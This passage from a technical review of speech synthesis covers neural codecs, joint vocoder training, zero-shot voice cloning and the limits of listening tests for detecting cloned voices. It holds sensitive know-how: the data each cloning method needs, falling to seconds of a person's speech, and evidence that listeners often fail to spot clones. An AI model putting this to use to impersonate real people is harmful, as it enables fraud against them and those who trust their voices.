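Lim and colleagues compared JETS with public systems from one software toolkit. In the two rows labelled "chain", a version of FastSpeech 2 passes a mel spectrogram to HiFi-GAN. Each of 20 sentences received 20 ratings.

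| System | MOS | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| JETS | 4.02 | 1.3% |
| Chain, trained separately and then fine-tuned together | 3.96 | 1.5% |
| Chain, trained together from the start | 3.93 | 1.5% |
| VITS | 3.82 | 3.6% |
| Real recordings | 4.08 | 1.0% |

The confidence intervals of JETS and both chains overlap, and training the two networks together from the start did not beat fine-tuning them together afterwards. VITS came last, although it had beaten every two-network system in its creators' own test. Lim and colleagues suggest that VITS may have done worse because of errors in converting letters to phonemes and because such a complicated model is difficult to train. Together, the two papers provide good evidence that joint training is simpler, but weak evidence that it sounds better than careful fine-tuning.

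### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

Researchers describe very different systems as "end-to-end". Kong et al. use the term to mean that text goes in and audio comes out, so they apply it to Tacotron 2 followed by HiFi-GAN even though the two networks were trained separately. Kim et al. and Lim et al. mean that one training run adjusts the whole path from phonemes to waveform. Even VITS relies on separate software to convert text into phonemes.

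The term "end-to-end" is still ambiguous. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *JoyAI-Voice 2.0*, call their system end-to-end, but the network that produces its waveforms stays fixed while the rest trains. Asking which networks train together is therefore more informative than asking whether a system is end-to-end.

### Neural codecs turn speech into tokens

Another replacement for the mel spectrogram came from audio compression. A codec has an encoder that compresses sound and a decoder that restores it. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021) uses neural networks for both, trained together with a quantiser between them that replaces each encoded frame with entries from a fixed list, or codebook.

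SoundStream's encoder produces one vector for every 320 samples, which is 75 vectors per second at 24,000 samples per second. At 6,000 bits per second, each vector gets 80 bits. A single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries to use all 80 bits, far too many to store.

Residual quantisation solves this with several small codebooks. The first gives a rough match, the second approximates the remaining error, and so on. Suppose the value to encode is 7.3:

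| Codebook | Entries | Closest entry | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 5, 10 | 5 | 2.3 |
| Second | −2, 0, 2 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Third | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

The result is 5 + 2 + 0.5 = 7.5. The three codebooks hold three entries each, so nine stored entries give 27 combinations. With eight codebooks of 1,024 vectors each, SoundStream stores 8,192 vectors but can represent 2⁸⁰ combinations. The tokens are the positions of the chosen entries in their codebooks, and one second of audio becomes 600 of these whole numbers.

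The decoder closely resembles a GAN vocoder. Zeghidour and colleagues based its design and losses on MelGAN and HiFi-GAN. They used MelGAN's three discriminators and added one that receives the Fourier transform of the sound, including phase. They report that learning the encoder gave much better audio at a given bit rate than starting from mel spectrograms.

Later codecs kept most of this design. *WaveRVQ* notes that SoundStream, EnCodec and the Descript Audio Codec all use residual quantisation, and *SpectroStream* (2025) describes the last two as similar to SoundStream, with changes to the networks and losses.

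### Predicting tokens with a language model

A language model predicts the next token of a text from the earlier ones. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) applied this to speech with VALL-E, which predicts EnCodec tokens from phonemes and a short voice sample. EnCodec's decoder then produces the waveform.

The model assigns a probability to every token in the codebook and the program picks one, much as WaveNet does with sample values. This avoids averaging, and the sequence is far shorter than a waveform. According to *RALL-E* (2024), VALL-E uses eight tokens per frame. It predicts the first token of every frame in order, then fills in each of the other seven layers for all frames at once. At SoundStream's frame rate, this would take 75 sequential steps per second of speech, compared with 16,000 for the original WaveNet.

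Recent systems still use tokens, including the small one described in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (2026). But tokens limit how much detail can reach the decoder. In *Tenlai-TTS 2.0*, Gao, Ren and colleagues (2026) calculate that the tokens of Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS carry at most 200 bits per second, compared with 6,000 for SoundStream. A system with such limited tokens needs another network to restore the missing detail, and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS uses flow matching for this.

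The two versions of Qwen3-TTS illustrate the choice. One uses a single codebook, at most 380 bits per second, and produces audio with flow matching and a vocoder. The other uses 16 codebooks, at 2,200 bits per second, and decodes its tokens directly.

### Predicting continuous latents

Some systems from 2026 skip the codebooks and predict the latents directly, as vectors of continuous values. A language model can't list a probability for every possible vector, so these systems add a small diffusion or flow-matching network. The language model's output guides this network, which generates the latents for the next piece of speech.

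Continuous latents can keep more detail, but small errors are more likely to build up. If a codebook contains only 0, 5 and 10, the model has to choose one of them, so its next step always starts from a valid value. A continuous model might produce 5.2 instead of 5, and the next step then takes that 0.2 error as part of its input. Over a long passage, such errors can change the voice or disrupt the prosody.

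More detail also makes prediction harder. Gao and colleagues limit it by adding noise with standard deviation σ to latents of unit average power. With D values per frame, the latents can carry at most

(D/2) · log₂(1 + 1/σ²)

bits per frame. For 384 values and σ = 0.5 this is about 446 bits, or 11,100 bits per second at 25 frames per second. Reducing σ to 0.2 doubles the limit to 22,600. The decoder then reconstructed recordings better, but the synthetic speech got worse because the language model could not predict the latents as well. Mel spectrograms make a similar compromise by leaving out phase.

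### What produces the waveform in three systems from 2026

VoxCPM2, JoyAI-Voice 2.0 and FireRedTTS3 all predict continuous latents, and in each a separate decoder turns them into sound.

| System | Latent frames per second | Language-model steps per second | Network that produces the waveform | Output samples per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCPM2 | 25 | 6.25 | Convolutional decoder | 48,000 |
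| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 25 | 12.5 | Decoder of the same design | 48,000 |
| FireRedTTS3 | 25 | 6.25 | Transformer and inverse Fourier transform | 24,000 |

VoxCPM2 (VoxCPM Team, 2026, *VoxCPM2 Technical Report*) uses 64 latent values per frame, or 1,600 per second, less than a quarter of the 6,890 per second in a typical mel spectrogram. It rounds each value in the language model's internal plan to one of nine levels to limit the build-up of errors. A second network restores finer detail, and a diffusion network generates four frames at a time. The decoder then lengthens the sequence by a factor of 1,920, in six steps.

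*VoxCPM* (2025) describes training the original decoder separately from the language model, with multi-period and multi-scale discriminators and a mel-spectrogram loss, much like HiFi-GAN. VoxCPM2's decoder has wider layers and a higher output rate but otherwise the same design, so its training was probably similar.

JoyAI-Voice 2.0 borrows the architecture of VoxCPM2's encoder and decoder, though Chen, Dong and colleagues do not state which losses they trained them with. For stability, the system gives its language model two summaries of the preceding speech. One comes from a speech recogniser and mainly covers the words, while the other preserves the voice and fine acoustic detail. Training also adds a little noise to the latents, which probably makes the model more tolerant of its own errors.

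In *FireRedTTS3*, Shen, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a decoder that predicts a Fourier spectrum, as Vocos does. They used adversarial, feature-matching and mel-spectrogram losses, plus a loss that pulls the latents towards the internal features of a network trained to understand speech. This last loss makes the latents easier to predict from text.

These three systems therefore do without a mel spectrogram, but they still have one part that predicts a compact representation and another that decodes it into sound. At least some decoders of this kind still use GAN training. The decoder in *CtrlSpeech* (2026), another system with continuous latents, follows BigVGAN. The codec in *Voxtral TTS* (2026) trains with discriminators at eight frequency resolutions, but uses feature matching instead of the usual loss for fooling them.

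It is less certain whether listeners notice the detail that tokens lose. In a test by the VoxCPM Team, VoxCPM2 scored 4.78 for naturalness, while the token-based Qwen3-TTS scored 4.80 and Fish Audio S2 4.77. These scores are all close to the maximum of 5, so the test may have been too easy to separate the systems.

### The mismatch returns

A decoder trained on latents from real recordings has the same problem as a vocoder trained on real spectrograms, because in use it receives predicted inputs instead. Gao and colleagues address this in two stages. They first train the encoder, language model and decoder jointly with a recogniser that identifies the words and the speaker. They then pass the language model's predicted latents through the decoder and recogniser, and use the resulting errors to improve the predictions while the decoder adapts to predicted latents. The recogniser stays fixed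 during this second stage because it could otherwise reduce the loss by adapting to the mistakes.

The second stage reduced the character error rate on difficult Chinese sentences from 8.32% to 7.08%. Error rates on ordinary sentences were already low and fell less, from 0.82% to 0.74% of characters in Chinese and from 1.32% to 1.27% of words in English. Even this system still uses a mel spectrogram near the end, which its decoder produces and a pretrained vocoder turns into sound.

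## Copying a voice from a short recording

Voice cloning produces new speech that sounds like a particular person, using recordings of that person. It differs from multi-speaker synthesis, in which a system can speak only in the voices from its training data. One such system, Deep Voice 3, learned more than 2,400 voices (Jia, Zhang et al., 2018, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*). Voice cloning also differs from voice conversion, which starts from speech instead of text and changes the voice but keeps the words.

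Neural text-to-speech systems can copy a new voice by fine-tuning on recordings of it, computing a speaker embedding, or continuing a recorded prompt.

### Fine-tuning on the person's recordings

Developers can fine-tune a network trained on many speakers with recordings of one more, much as MAP and MLLR adapt a statistical voice.

Training a network on each new voice takes time and data. Jia and colleagues report that VoiceLoop, an early neural system that could learn new voices, needed tens of minutes of transcribed speech for good results. They also describe a Deep Voice 3 experiment comparing fine-tuning with computing an embedding directly from the recording. Fine-tuning took hundreds of training steps per voice, and the result sounded less natural when only a little of the person's speech was available. A clip of a few seconds lacks many of the sounds of a language, so the network has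 little to learn them from.

### A speaker embedding from a verification network

Jia and colleagues cloned voices without training on the new speaker, an approach known as zero-shot cloning. Their system has three separately trained networks.

The speaker encoder turns a recording into an embedding of 256 numbers. It learned this through speaker verification, a task in which embeddings should be similar for clips of the same person and different for clips of different people. It trained on 36 million short, untranscribed clips from 18,000 Americans. The encoder cuts a new recording into overlapping 0.8-second windows, computes an embedding for each and averages the embeddings. A five-second clip gives 11 full windows.

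The second network is a version of Tacotron 2 that receives the embedding along with the text. In training, the embedding comes from the same recording that the network must reproduce, so the network learns which sounds go with which embeddings. For a new person, it receives an embedding that wasn't in its training data and produces a matching mel spectrogram. It can also use a random embedding, which produces a voice that doesn't belong to a real person. The third network, a WaveNet vocoder, converts the spectrogram into a waveform.

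Jia and colleagues trained one version on VCTK, 44 hours of clean speech by 109 people, and another on 436 hours of LibriSpeech audiobook recordings by 1,172 people. They synthesised 100 phrases in the voices of 10 or 11 new speakers, using about five seconds of speech from each. The VCTK version scored 4.20 for naturalness and the LibriSpeech version 4.12, compared with 4.49 and 4.42 for real recordings.

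In a separate test, raters compared each clip with a real recording of the target speaker and scored the similarity of the voices from 1 to 5:

| Clip compared with the target speaker | VCTK | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Another recording of the same person | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Clone of a speaker from the training data | 4.22 | 3.28 |
| Clone of a new speaker | 3.28 | 3.03 |
| Different person of the same gender | 2.25 | 1.83 |
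| Person of a different gender | 1.15 | 1.04 |

On both datasets, clones of new speakers scored a little less than halfway between a different person of the same gender and the real person in similarity to the real person. The system was therefore much better at producing speech than at imitating a particular speaker. According to Jia and colleagues, the cloned speech had the right gender, pitch range and formant range but lost finer traits, such as characteristic prosody. Accent was also a problem, because the encoder had learned only from North American speech and most VCTK speakers have British accents.

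### A recorded prompt that the model continues

VALL-E, introduced in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, clones a voice by continuing a recording, without needing to summarise the voice in an embedding. Suppose the sample is someone saying "the train is late", and the new text is "meet me at nine". The model receives the phonemes of both sentences, followed by the audio tokens of the sample. It then predicts the audio tokens that would follow if the same person went on to say the second sentence. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes the same procedure for the model's successor.

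At 75 frames per second and eight tokens per frame, a three-second sample provides 1,800 tokens, which capture the room, the microphone and the speaker's mood as well as the voice. In training, the model predicts the rest of a recording from its start, and all of these usually stay the same throughout. The model learns to keep them constant, so an angry sample recorded in an echoing room tends to produce angry speech with an echo.

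VALL-E trained on 60,000 hours of English by more than 7,000 speakers, with transcripts from a speech recogniser. Earlier systems had used at most about 600 hours. In listening tests with speakers absent from the training data, VALL-E beat YourTTS, the best earlier zero-shot system:

| Test | LibriSpeech | VCTK |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness compared with YourTTS, from −3 to 3 | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| Gain in similarity score over YourTTS | +0.93 | +0.11 |

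On VCTK, listeners rated VALL-E 0.04 above real recordings for naturalness, which is practically a tie. Voice similarity improved a lot on LibriSpeech but only slightly on VCTK, so three seconds of speech did not always produce a much closer copy than before.

### Current systems combine these methods

Continuing a prompt has a practical drawback, because the system needs a transcript of the sample. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Confucius4-TTS*, describe an alternative that supplies the sample's audio tokens without a transcript, as background information instead of the beginning of the new speech. VoxCPM2 can use the sample in either way or both. The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* compares them on difficult Chinese sentences:

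| Use of the sample | Character error rate | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Background only | 6.85% | 70.0 |
| Continuation only | 8.16% | 72.4 |
| Both | 7.44% | 74.9 |

Continuation copies the voice more closely but makes more mistakes, perhaps because the model also has to continue the sample's rhythm. In Confucius4-TTS, which normally uses an embedding, switching to continuation raised English similarity from 70.0 to 71.5 (the maximum here is 100 instead of 1) and the word error rate from 1.49% to 1.68%.

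Embeddings can still give higher similarity scores than audio tokens. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can use either an embedding or the audio tokens of a sample. Its average similarity was 81.2 with embeddings and 69.8 with audio tokens.

### The vocoder does not choose the voice

In the system by Jia and colleagues, the vocoder works without the speaker embedding because the mel spectrogram already contains the features that distinguish the voice. In one of their examples, a man's harmonics are closer together than those of two women because his F0 is lower. His second formant in one vowel is at mel band 35, while one woman's is near band 40. The vocoder turns these patterns into sound, so the same weights produce a different person's voice when the spectrogram is in that person's voice.

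A vocoder for cloning has to work on voices absent from its training data, or someone would have to retrain it for each new person. Kumar and colleagues tested MelGAN on unseen VCTK speakers, using spectrograms of real recordings. MelGAN scored 3.49 for naturalness, compared with 4.19 for the recordings. Kong and colleagues later tested HiFi-GAN V1 on nine VCTK speakers held out from training. It scored 3.77, almost the same as the recordings' 3.79.

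The recordings got very different scores in the two tests, so MelGAN's 3.49 and HiFi-GAN's 3.77 are not directly comparable. But MelGAN scored 0.70 below the recordings and HiFi-GAN only 0.02 below, which suggests that HiFi-GAN largely removed the vocoder as an obstacle to cloning. The spectrogram still has to imitate the voice well, because even a perfect vocoder would make a poor imitation clearer but no closer to the speaker. Confucius4-TTS keeps the two tasks separate by using a ready-made BigVGAN vocoder for every voice.

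### Cloning scores in 2026

Seed-TTS-Eval is the most widely used cloning test. It has 1,088 English samples, 2,020 Chinese samples and a set of difficult Chinese sentences. Each sample pairs a short recording with a new sentence to speak in the same voice. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* compares its system with two others that predict continuous latents, VoxCPM2 and FireRedTTS3 by Shen and colleagues. Errors are counted in words for English and characters for Chinese.

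| System | English errors | English similarity | Chinese errors | Chinese similarity | Difficult Chinese errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 | 1.27% | 73.9 | 0.74% | 77.1 | 5.53% |
| FireRedTTS3 | 1.64% | 77.2 | 1.01% | 80.9 | 6.50% |
| VoxCPM2 | 1.84% | 75.3 | 0.97% | 79.5 | 8.13% |

Of the three systems, JoyAI-Voice 2.0 made the fewest errors but had the lowest similarity to the recorded voice. On ordinary sentences, all three made fewer than two errors per hundred words or characters.

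In *ZONOS2 Technical Report*, Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues (2026) criticise Seed-TTS-Eval for covering only two languages, using only read speech and scoring it with outdated networks. The same group later built ZTTS2-Eval, with more than 74,000 utterances. One part has clean, read speech in 35 languages, and the other has everyday recordings in 20 languages. Clark and colleagues report these results for their own ZONOS3-Mini, VoxCPM2 and real recordings:

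| Speech | Errors, clean | Similarity, clean | Errors, everyday | Similarity, everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 9.66% | 70.7 | 9.19% | 79.3 |
| VoxCPM2, with transcript of the sample | 12.47% | 86.2 | 5.12% | 77.8 |
| ZONOS3-Mini, with embedding | 7.79% | 83.4 | 4.81% | 77.3 |

The similarity scores come from a different network, so they cannot be compared with those from Seed-TTS-Eval. On clean speech, the output of both systems scored well above real recordings of the person they were copying.

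### How a clone can score higher than the real person

A cloned voice can score higher than the person's real speech on a speaker similarity test because the two scores come from different comparisons. The score for real speech compares two separate recordings of the person, who may have been closer to the microphone or more tired in one of them, while the clone's score compares its output with the sample that the system copied. A speaker embedding contains some information about the recording as well as the voice, so a system can raise its score by copying both.

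A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose the similarity score is

0.7 · v + 0.3 · r,

where v measures how well the voices match and r how well the recording conditions match. Two real recordings of one person made in unrelated conditions have v = 1 and r = 0, for a score of 0.70. A clone with an imperfect voice (v = 0.8) that reproduces the conditions of its sample exactly (r = 1) scores 0.86. Compared with a different recording of the person, the same clone would score only 0.56.

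Clark and colleagues found that speech from an early version of ZONOS3-Mini had a similarity of 58.0 to the sample it copied, but only 52.2 to another recording of the same speaker.

Developers can also train a system to raise the score itself. ZONOS3-Mini's final training rewarded low error rates and high similarity, measured by the same networks that Clark and colleagues used in most of the evaluation. JoyAI-Voice 2.0 also used speaker similarity as a reward. Such training may improve the voice, but it may also exploit quirks of the scoring network that no listener would notice.

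Listeners' ratings sometimes differ from the network's scores. On Seed-TTS-Eval, LongCat-Audio-DiT scored higher for similarity than VoxCPM2 in both English (78.6 against 75.3) and Chinese (81.8 against 79.5). But in a blind test, 50 listeners rated VoxCPM2 higher for similarity (4.74 against 4.65). The *VoxCPM2 Technical Report* suggests that people are more sensitive to personal characteristics and a consistent speaking style.

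Error rates need similar caution, because a clone that speaks more clearly than the original speaker gets a better score without being a better copy. On everyday recordings, where people mumble and hesitate, the recogniser made almost twice as many errors on real speech as on the clones.

### Where cloning is still weak

Shen and colleagues compared systems on a test with 24 languages and two reference speakers per language. FireRedTTS3 had an average error rate of 3.75% and a similarity of 84.8, compared with 6.79% and 82.3 for VoxCPM2. In Czech and Romanian, which were not in its training data, VoxCPM2 could copy the voice but could not pronounce the language reliably. Its error rates were 24.13% in Czech and 21.58% in Romanian, while its similarity was 78.3 and 79.7.

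Some of the apparent weakness comes from the recogniser. Every system had an error rate above 30% in Cantonese, which Shen and colleagues attribute mainly to the recogniser's poor accuracy in that language. VoxCPM2's error rate in Hindi was 19.70% on this test but 0.79% on its developers' own test, which used different sentences and a different recogniser.

Cloning can also fail when the text is in a different language from the sample. Wang and colleagues report that when systems read Chinese text using Japanese samples, the error rate was 4.20% for VoxCPM2 and 4.87% for Confucius4-TTS, but 52.64% for another recent system, OmniVoice.

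Clark and colleagues trained add-on weights to give ZONOS3-Mini's English any of 14 foreign accents. With the add-on at full strength, a classifier recognised the intended accent in 39% of clips, up from 13% without it, but the word error rate rose from 3.71% to 14.26%.

The speaker embedding in ZONOS2 originally contained the sample's background noise, pauses and words, and poor recordings made the generated speech worse. Clark and colleagues reduced this problem with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the features that vary most between speakers relative to how much they vary between recordings of the same speaker. They also added noise and echo to the samples in training while keeping the target speech clean. A "quality mode" makes the output even clearer but less like the speaker. For everyday Spanish recordings, it reduced the word error rate from 5.38% to 2.10% and similarity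 from 69.4 to 63.3.

A few seconds of calm speech contain little information about how the person sounds when frightened or amused. A system can copy the sound of a voice well but express emotion less convincingly. Wang and colleagues asked fluent speakers to rank six systems without knowing which was which. For Chinese voices speaking English, Confucius4-TTS had the best average rank for vocal likeness (1.60) but averaged 2.95 for emotion, where VoxCPM2 led with 1.75.

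### How much speech each method needs

The amount of speech needed to copy a person's voice has fallen from hours to seconds, mainly because newer systems learn from other people's speech how voices vary. A few suitable seconds can come from a recording made for another purpose, so the person's cooperation matters less. The figures below are amounts that developers used or considered necessary, and they do not produce equal quality.

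| Method | Speech from the person | Speech from other people | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit selection, custom AT&T voice | 10 to 40 hours | None | *Voice Cloning* |
| Statistical synthesis with speaker adaptation | 5 to 7 minutes | An average voice from many speakers | Tokuda and colleagues |
| Neural network for one voice, Tacotron 2 | 24.6 hours | None | Shen, Pang and colleagues |
| Neural adaptation, VoiceLoop | Tens of minutes | A multi-speaker training set | Jia and colleagues |
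| Speaker embedding | About 5 seconds | 44 or 436 hours, plus 36 million clips for the encoder | Jia and colleagues |
| Recorded prompt, VALL-E | 3 seconds | 60,000 hours | *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* |
| Embedding or audio tokens, ZONOS3-Mini | 1 to 60 seconds, the range used in training | 6.1 million hours | Clark and colleagues |

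## What listening tests show about sounding human

Kong and colleagues called HiFi-GAN's speech "nearly indistinguishable from the human voice". They based this on listeners' ratings of separate clips, which averaged 0.09 points lower for the largest version than for real recordings, and did not test whether listeners could tell the two apart.

"Human-level" speech can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test:

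| Claim | What listeners do |
|---|---|
| It gets the same ratings as recordings | Rate one clip at a time |
| Nobody prefers the recordings | Compare two versions of a sentence |
| Nobody can tell it from a real voice | Decide whether a voice is real or synthetic |
| It passes for a particular person | Decide whether the speaker is someone they know |

### Tacotron 2 and its speaker, side by side

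Shen and colleagues tested the first two claims on the same system. When raters heard one clip at a time, Tacotron 2 scored 4.53 ± 0.07 and the recordings 4.58 ± 0.05. If the two sets of ratings are independent, the true gap could range from −0.03 to 0.14, so there might be no gap.

In the second test, raters compared both versions of a sentence on a scale from −3 to 3, where a negative score means the rater preferred the recording. Over 100 sentences and 800 ratings, the average was −0.27 ± 0.16. The whole interval lies below zero, so raters preferred the recordings on average. Their comments suggest the main reason was occasional mispronunciation.

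Direct comparison is more sensitive because the same rater judges both versions of the same sentence, so strict raters and dull sentences matter less. A slightly odd pronunciation is also easier to notice right next to the normal one. For this reason, *TTSDS2* (2025) recommends direct comparison for "fine-grained comparisons" when ratings are all close to the top of the scale.

### Real recordings that lost 0.4 points

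The papers on MelGAN and HiFi-GAN tested some of the same systems and the same sets of recordings:

| Speech | Score in Kumar and colleagues | Score in Kong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| LJSpeech recordings | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| WaveGlow on LJSpeech | 4.11 | 3.81 |
| MelGAN on LJSpeech | 3.61 | 3.79 |
| VCTK recordings | 4.19 | 3.79 |
| MelGAN on new VCTK speakers | 3.49 | 3.50 |

WaveGlow's score fell by 0.30 points between the two papers, while MelGAN's rose by 0.18. Differences in training might explain those changes, but they can't explain why the VCTK recordings of human speakers fell by 0.40. Both groups found their listeners on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, but the people, the clips and the other systems in the test were different.

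Mixing the two columns gives misleading results. HiFi-GAN seems 0.68 points better than MelGAN for new VCTK speakers when each is compared with the recordings in its own paper, but its lead was only 0.27 when Kong and colleagues tested both vocoders together. Comparing scores from separate tests in the same paper can also mislead. HiFi-GAN scored 4.36 in one of Kong and colleagues' tests and real recordings scored 4.23 in another, but this doesn't show that HiFi-GAN is better than a human voice.

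### Listeners stretch the scale

One cause of such shifts is range-equalizing bias, the tendency of listeners to use the whole scale however good or bad the clips are. Suppose a listener always gave the worst system in a test a 1 and the best a 5, with the others spaced evenly by their quality q:

score = 1 + 4 · (q − q_min) / (q_max − q_min).

A system with a quality of 80 out of 100 would score 4.0 in a test where quality ranged from 20 to 100, but only 2.3 in a test where it ranged from 70 to 100.

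Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how strong this bias is with real listeners. They began with 187 systems, including some real speakers, that listeners had already rated in one large test. They then ran new tests with only the best 93, 46, 23 and 11.

In the smallest test, a system from 2011 scored 1.28 points lower than it had in the large one. None of the 11 systems tested there had received a 1 in the large test, but many of their new ratings were 1s. High ratings were still more common than low ones, so listeners did not fully spread their ratings across the scale. Of the 55 pairs among the 11 systems, 25 differed significantly in the smallest test, compared with two in the large one.

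This bias may have lowered Tacotron 2's scores as competing systems improved. Cooper and Yamagishi note that it scored 4.53 in the original paper, 4.20 in a study from 2020 and 3.01 in one from 2022. They add that the studies used different listeners, sentences, training data and vocoders, so the figures can't show how much of the drop is due to the bias.

Simon King has led the Blizzard Challenge since 2007. In *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026), he advises readers to ignore any comparison of mean opinion scores from different tests and calls the method "no longer fit for purpose". One of his complaints is that researchers rarely tell listeners what "naturalness" means, so people probably confuse it with audio quality.

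Synthetic speech sometimes scores higher than real speech in listening tests. King suspects that the real recordings were carelessly prepared in these cases. A sentence cut from a longer recording can have the wrong intonation when people hear it alone, and some recordings are noisy. Results also depend on who is listening. In the 2019 Blizzard Challenge, speech experts rated one system as natural as the recordings, but other groups of listeners did not.

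### Better tests

*Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (Cooper, Le Maguer and colleagues, 2025) gives guidelines for reviewers of speech papers. Its basic rule is that researchers comparing their system with others should include them all in the same listening test rather than copy scores from other papers. The clips should be equally loud, because volume affects the ratings. If the systems use different speakers, some of the difference in ratings may only reflect which speaker listeners prefer.

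They also recommend caution when researchers call two systems equivalent because a test found no significant difference. A small test finds few differences of any kind. With 50 independent ratings per system and a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error on the gap between two systems is

1.96 · √(0.8²/50 + 0.8²/50) ≈ 0.31.

A real gap of 0.2 would usually go unnoticed. To support a claim of equivalence, researchers can decide beforehand how large a gap would be negligible, say 0.1, and check that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit in either direction.

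Paired comparisons and difficult sentences make it easier to find differences. In best-worst scaling, listeners hear several versions and pick the best and the worst. In another method, listeners click while the speech is playing, which can show where in a sentence the problem is.

These methods matter more as systems improve. Bailly, André and colleagues write in *Hot topics in speech synthesis evaluation* that listeners who rate isolated sentences can no longer tell current systems from recordings, but finer comparisons of the same sentences still reveal weaknesses.

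### Is this a real voice?

A test of whether people can recognise synthetic speech has to count two kinds of error. Someone who calls every voice real will never doubt a real person but will also accept every clone. A standard measure that separates skill from this kind of bias is

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of real voices that listeners call real and F is the share of synthetic voices that they call real. The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. If people call real and synthetic voices real equally often, d′ is 0, whatever their bias.

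In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) tested 529 people with English and Mandarin speech from VITS. For each language, they used real and synthetic versions of 50 sentences in one female speaker's voice. About half the participants heard 20 clips one at a time and decided whether each was fake. They correctly identified 73.0% of the synthetic clips and 67.8% of the real ones.

The others heard both versions of a sentence and had to pick the fake. They were right 85.6% of the time. VITS had scored 4.43 in its original test on the same English speaker, and the recordings 4.46, so people could tell the two apart even though their ratings were nearly equal. The comparison is not exact, because Mai and colleagues used public versions of VITS, which may have been worse than the original.

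Listeners should do somewhat better when they judge two clips instead of one. For an unbiased listener, the expected share of correct answers with pairs is the area under the standard normal curve below d′/√2. The d′ of 1.07 from single clips predicts about 78%. The actual figure was higher, perhaps because small faults stand out when people hear the same sentence twice. Playing listeners five examples of synthetic speech beforehand helped only slightly.

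VITS learned each voice from many hours of speech. Two later experiments tested voices that ElevenLabs' Instant Voice Cloning tool had cloned from much less speech.

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 American speakers from their answers to two recording prompts. They had each clone repeat what the person had said in other recordings. Three hundred people heard 40 clips each, half of them real, and judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 67.4% of the real clips and 60.8% of the clones. Twenty-one percent of participants did no better than guessing on the clones.

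Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, used 40 speakers from VCTK and cloned each from about four minutes of recordings. They also had ElevenLabs invent 40 generic voices that did not copy anyone. They ran three tests in October 2024, each with 50 listeners from the UK. Listeners called these shares of the voices human:

| Voices | Test without clones | Test without generic voices | Test with all three |
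|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 81% | 62% | 72% |
| Clones | – | 58% | 70% |
| Generic AI | 41% | – | 39% |

The share of real recordings that listeners called human fell from 81% to 62% when the other voices were clones, even though the real recordings were the same in every test. Lavan and colleagues suggest that convincing clones made people doubt their own judgement. Yes-or-no answers, like ratings, therefore depend on context.

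These are the error rates for single clips in the three studies. I did not calculate any of them from individual listeners' responses, so d′ is approximate.

| Test | Real voices called synthetic | Synthetic voices called real | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mai and colleagues, VITS | 32.2% | 27.0% | 1.07 |
| Barrington and colleagues, clones | 32.6% | 39.2% | 0.73 |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones without generic voices | 38% | 58% | 0.10 |
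| Lavan and colleagues, clones with generic voices | 28% | 70% | 0.06 |

Listeners in Lavan and colleagues' tests could barely distinguish cloned voices from human ones, while those in the test by Barrington and colleagues had some success. How the clips were prepared may explain part of the difference. Lavan and colleagues removed breaths, background noise and hesitations from all the voices, regenerated clones that had obvious faults, and used only short sentences read aloud. Barrington and colleagues left in more of these clues, and some of their clips were spontaneous answers to questions.

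Spontaneous speech seems to help listeners tell real voices from clones. In a small follow-up with 30 listeners, Barrington and colleagues found a median accuracy of 56.7% for scripted clips and 76.7% for unscripted ones, though the unscripted clips also tended to be longer. In the main experiment, six recordings were judged correctly by everyone who heard them. All six were real, and five were unscripted, with audible "ums" and mouth clicks. This suggests that spontaneous speech may help listeners recognize real voices more than it helps them detect clones.

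Both experiments used ElevenLabs as it was before spring 2025, so newer clones may be harder to recognise.

### Is this the same person?

A cloned voice can sound human without sounding like the person it copies. Listeners rated the clones made by Jia and colleagues, for example, far higher for naturalness than for similarity to the speaker.

Barrington and colleagues tested identity separately, with 304 other listeners. Each heard pairs of clips with different words and decided whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told them that some of the voices might be synthetic. For comparison, the experimenters paired each speaker with the other speaker that a speaker-verification network rated most similar.

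| Pair | Median share of "same person" answers |
|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% |
| A real clip and that person's clone | 83.3% |
| Real clips of two similar-sounding people | 11.1% |

The clones therefore sounded much more like the real person than a similar-sounding stranger did. However, only 27% of listeners accepted every pair that included a clone, compared with about 59% who accepted every pair of real clips from one person.

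People recognised about 61% of the voice clones as AI-generated when asked whether the voice was real, but usually accepted them as the same person when asked about identity. A listener may well think that a voice is a friend's and also that a computer produced it.

### Voices that listeners know

The listeners in all these experiments did not know the speakers. Matching two clips of a stranger is a different task from recognising a parent or a colleague from memory. Someone who knows the speaker may notice a wrong accent or unusual stress, but may also hear what they expect.

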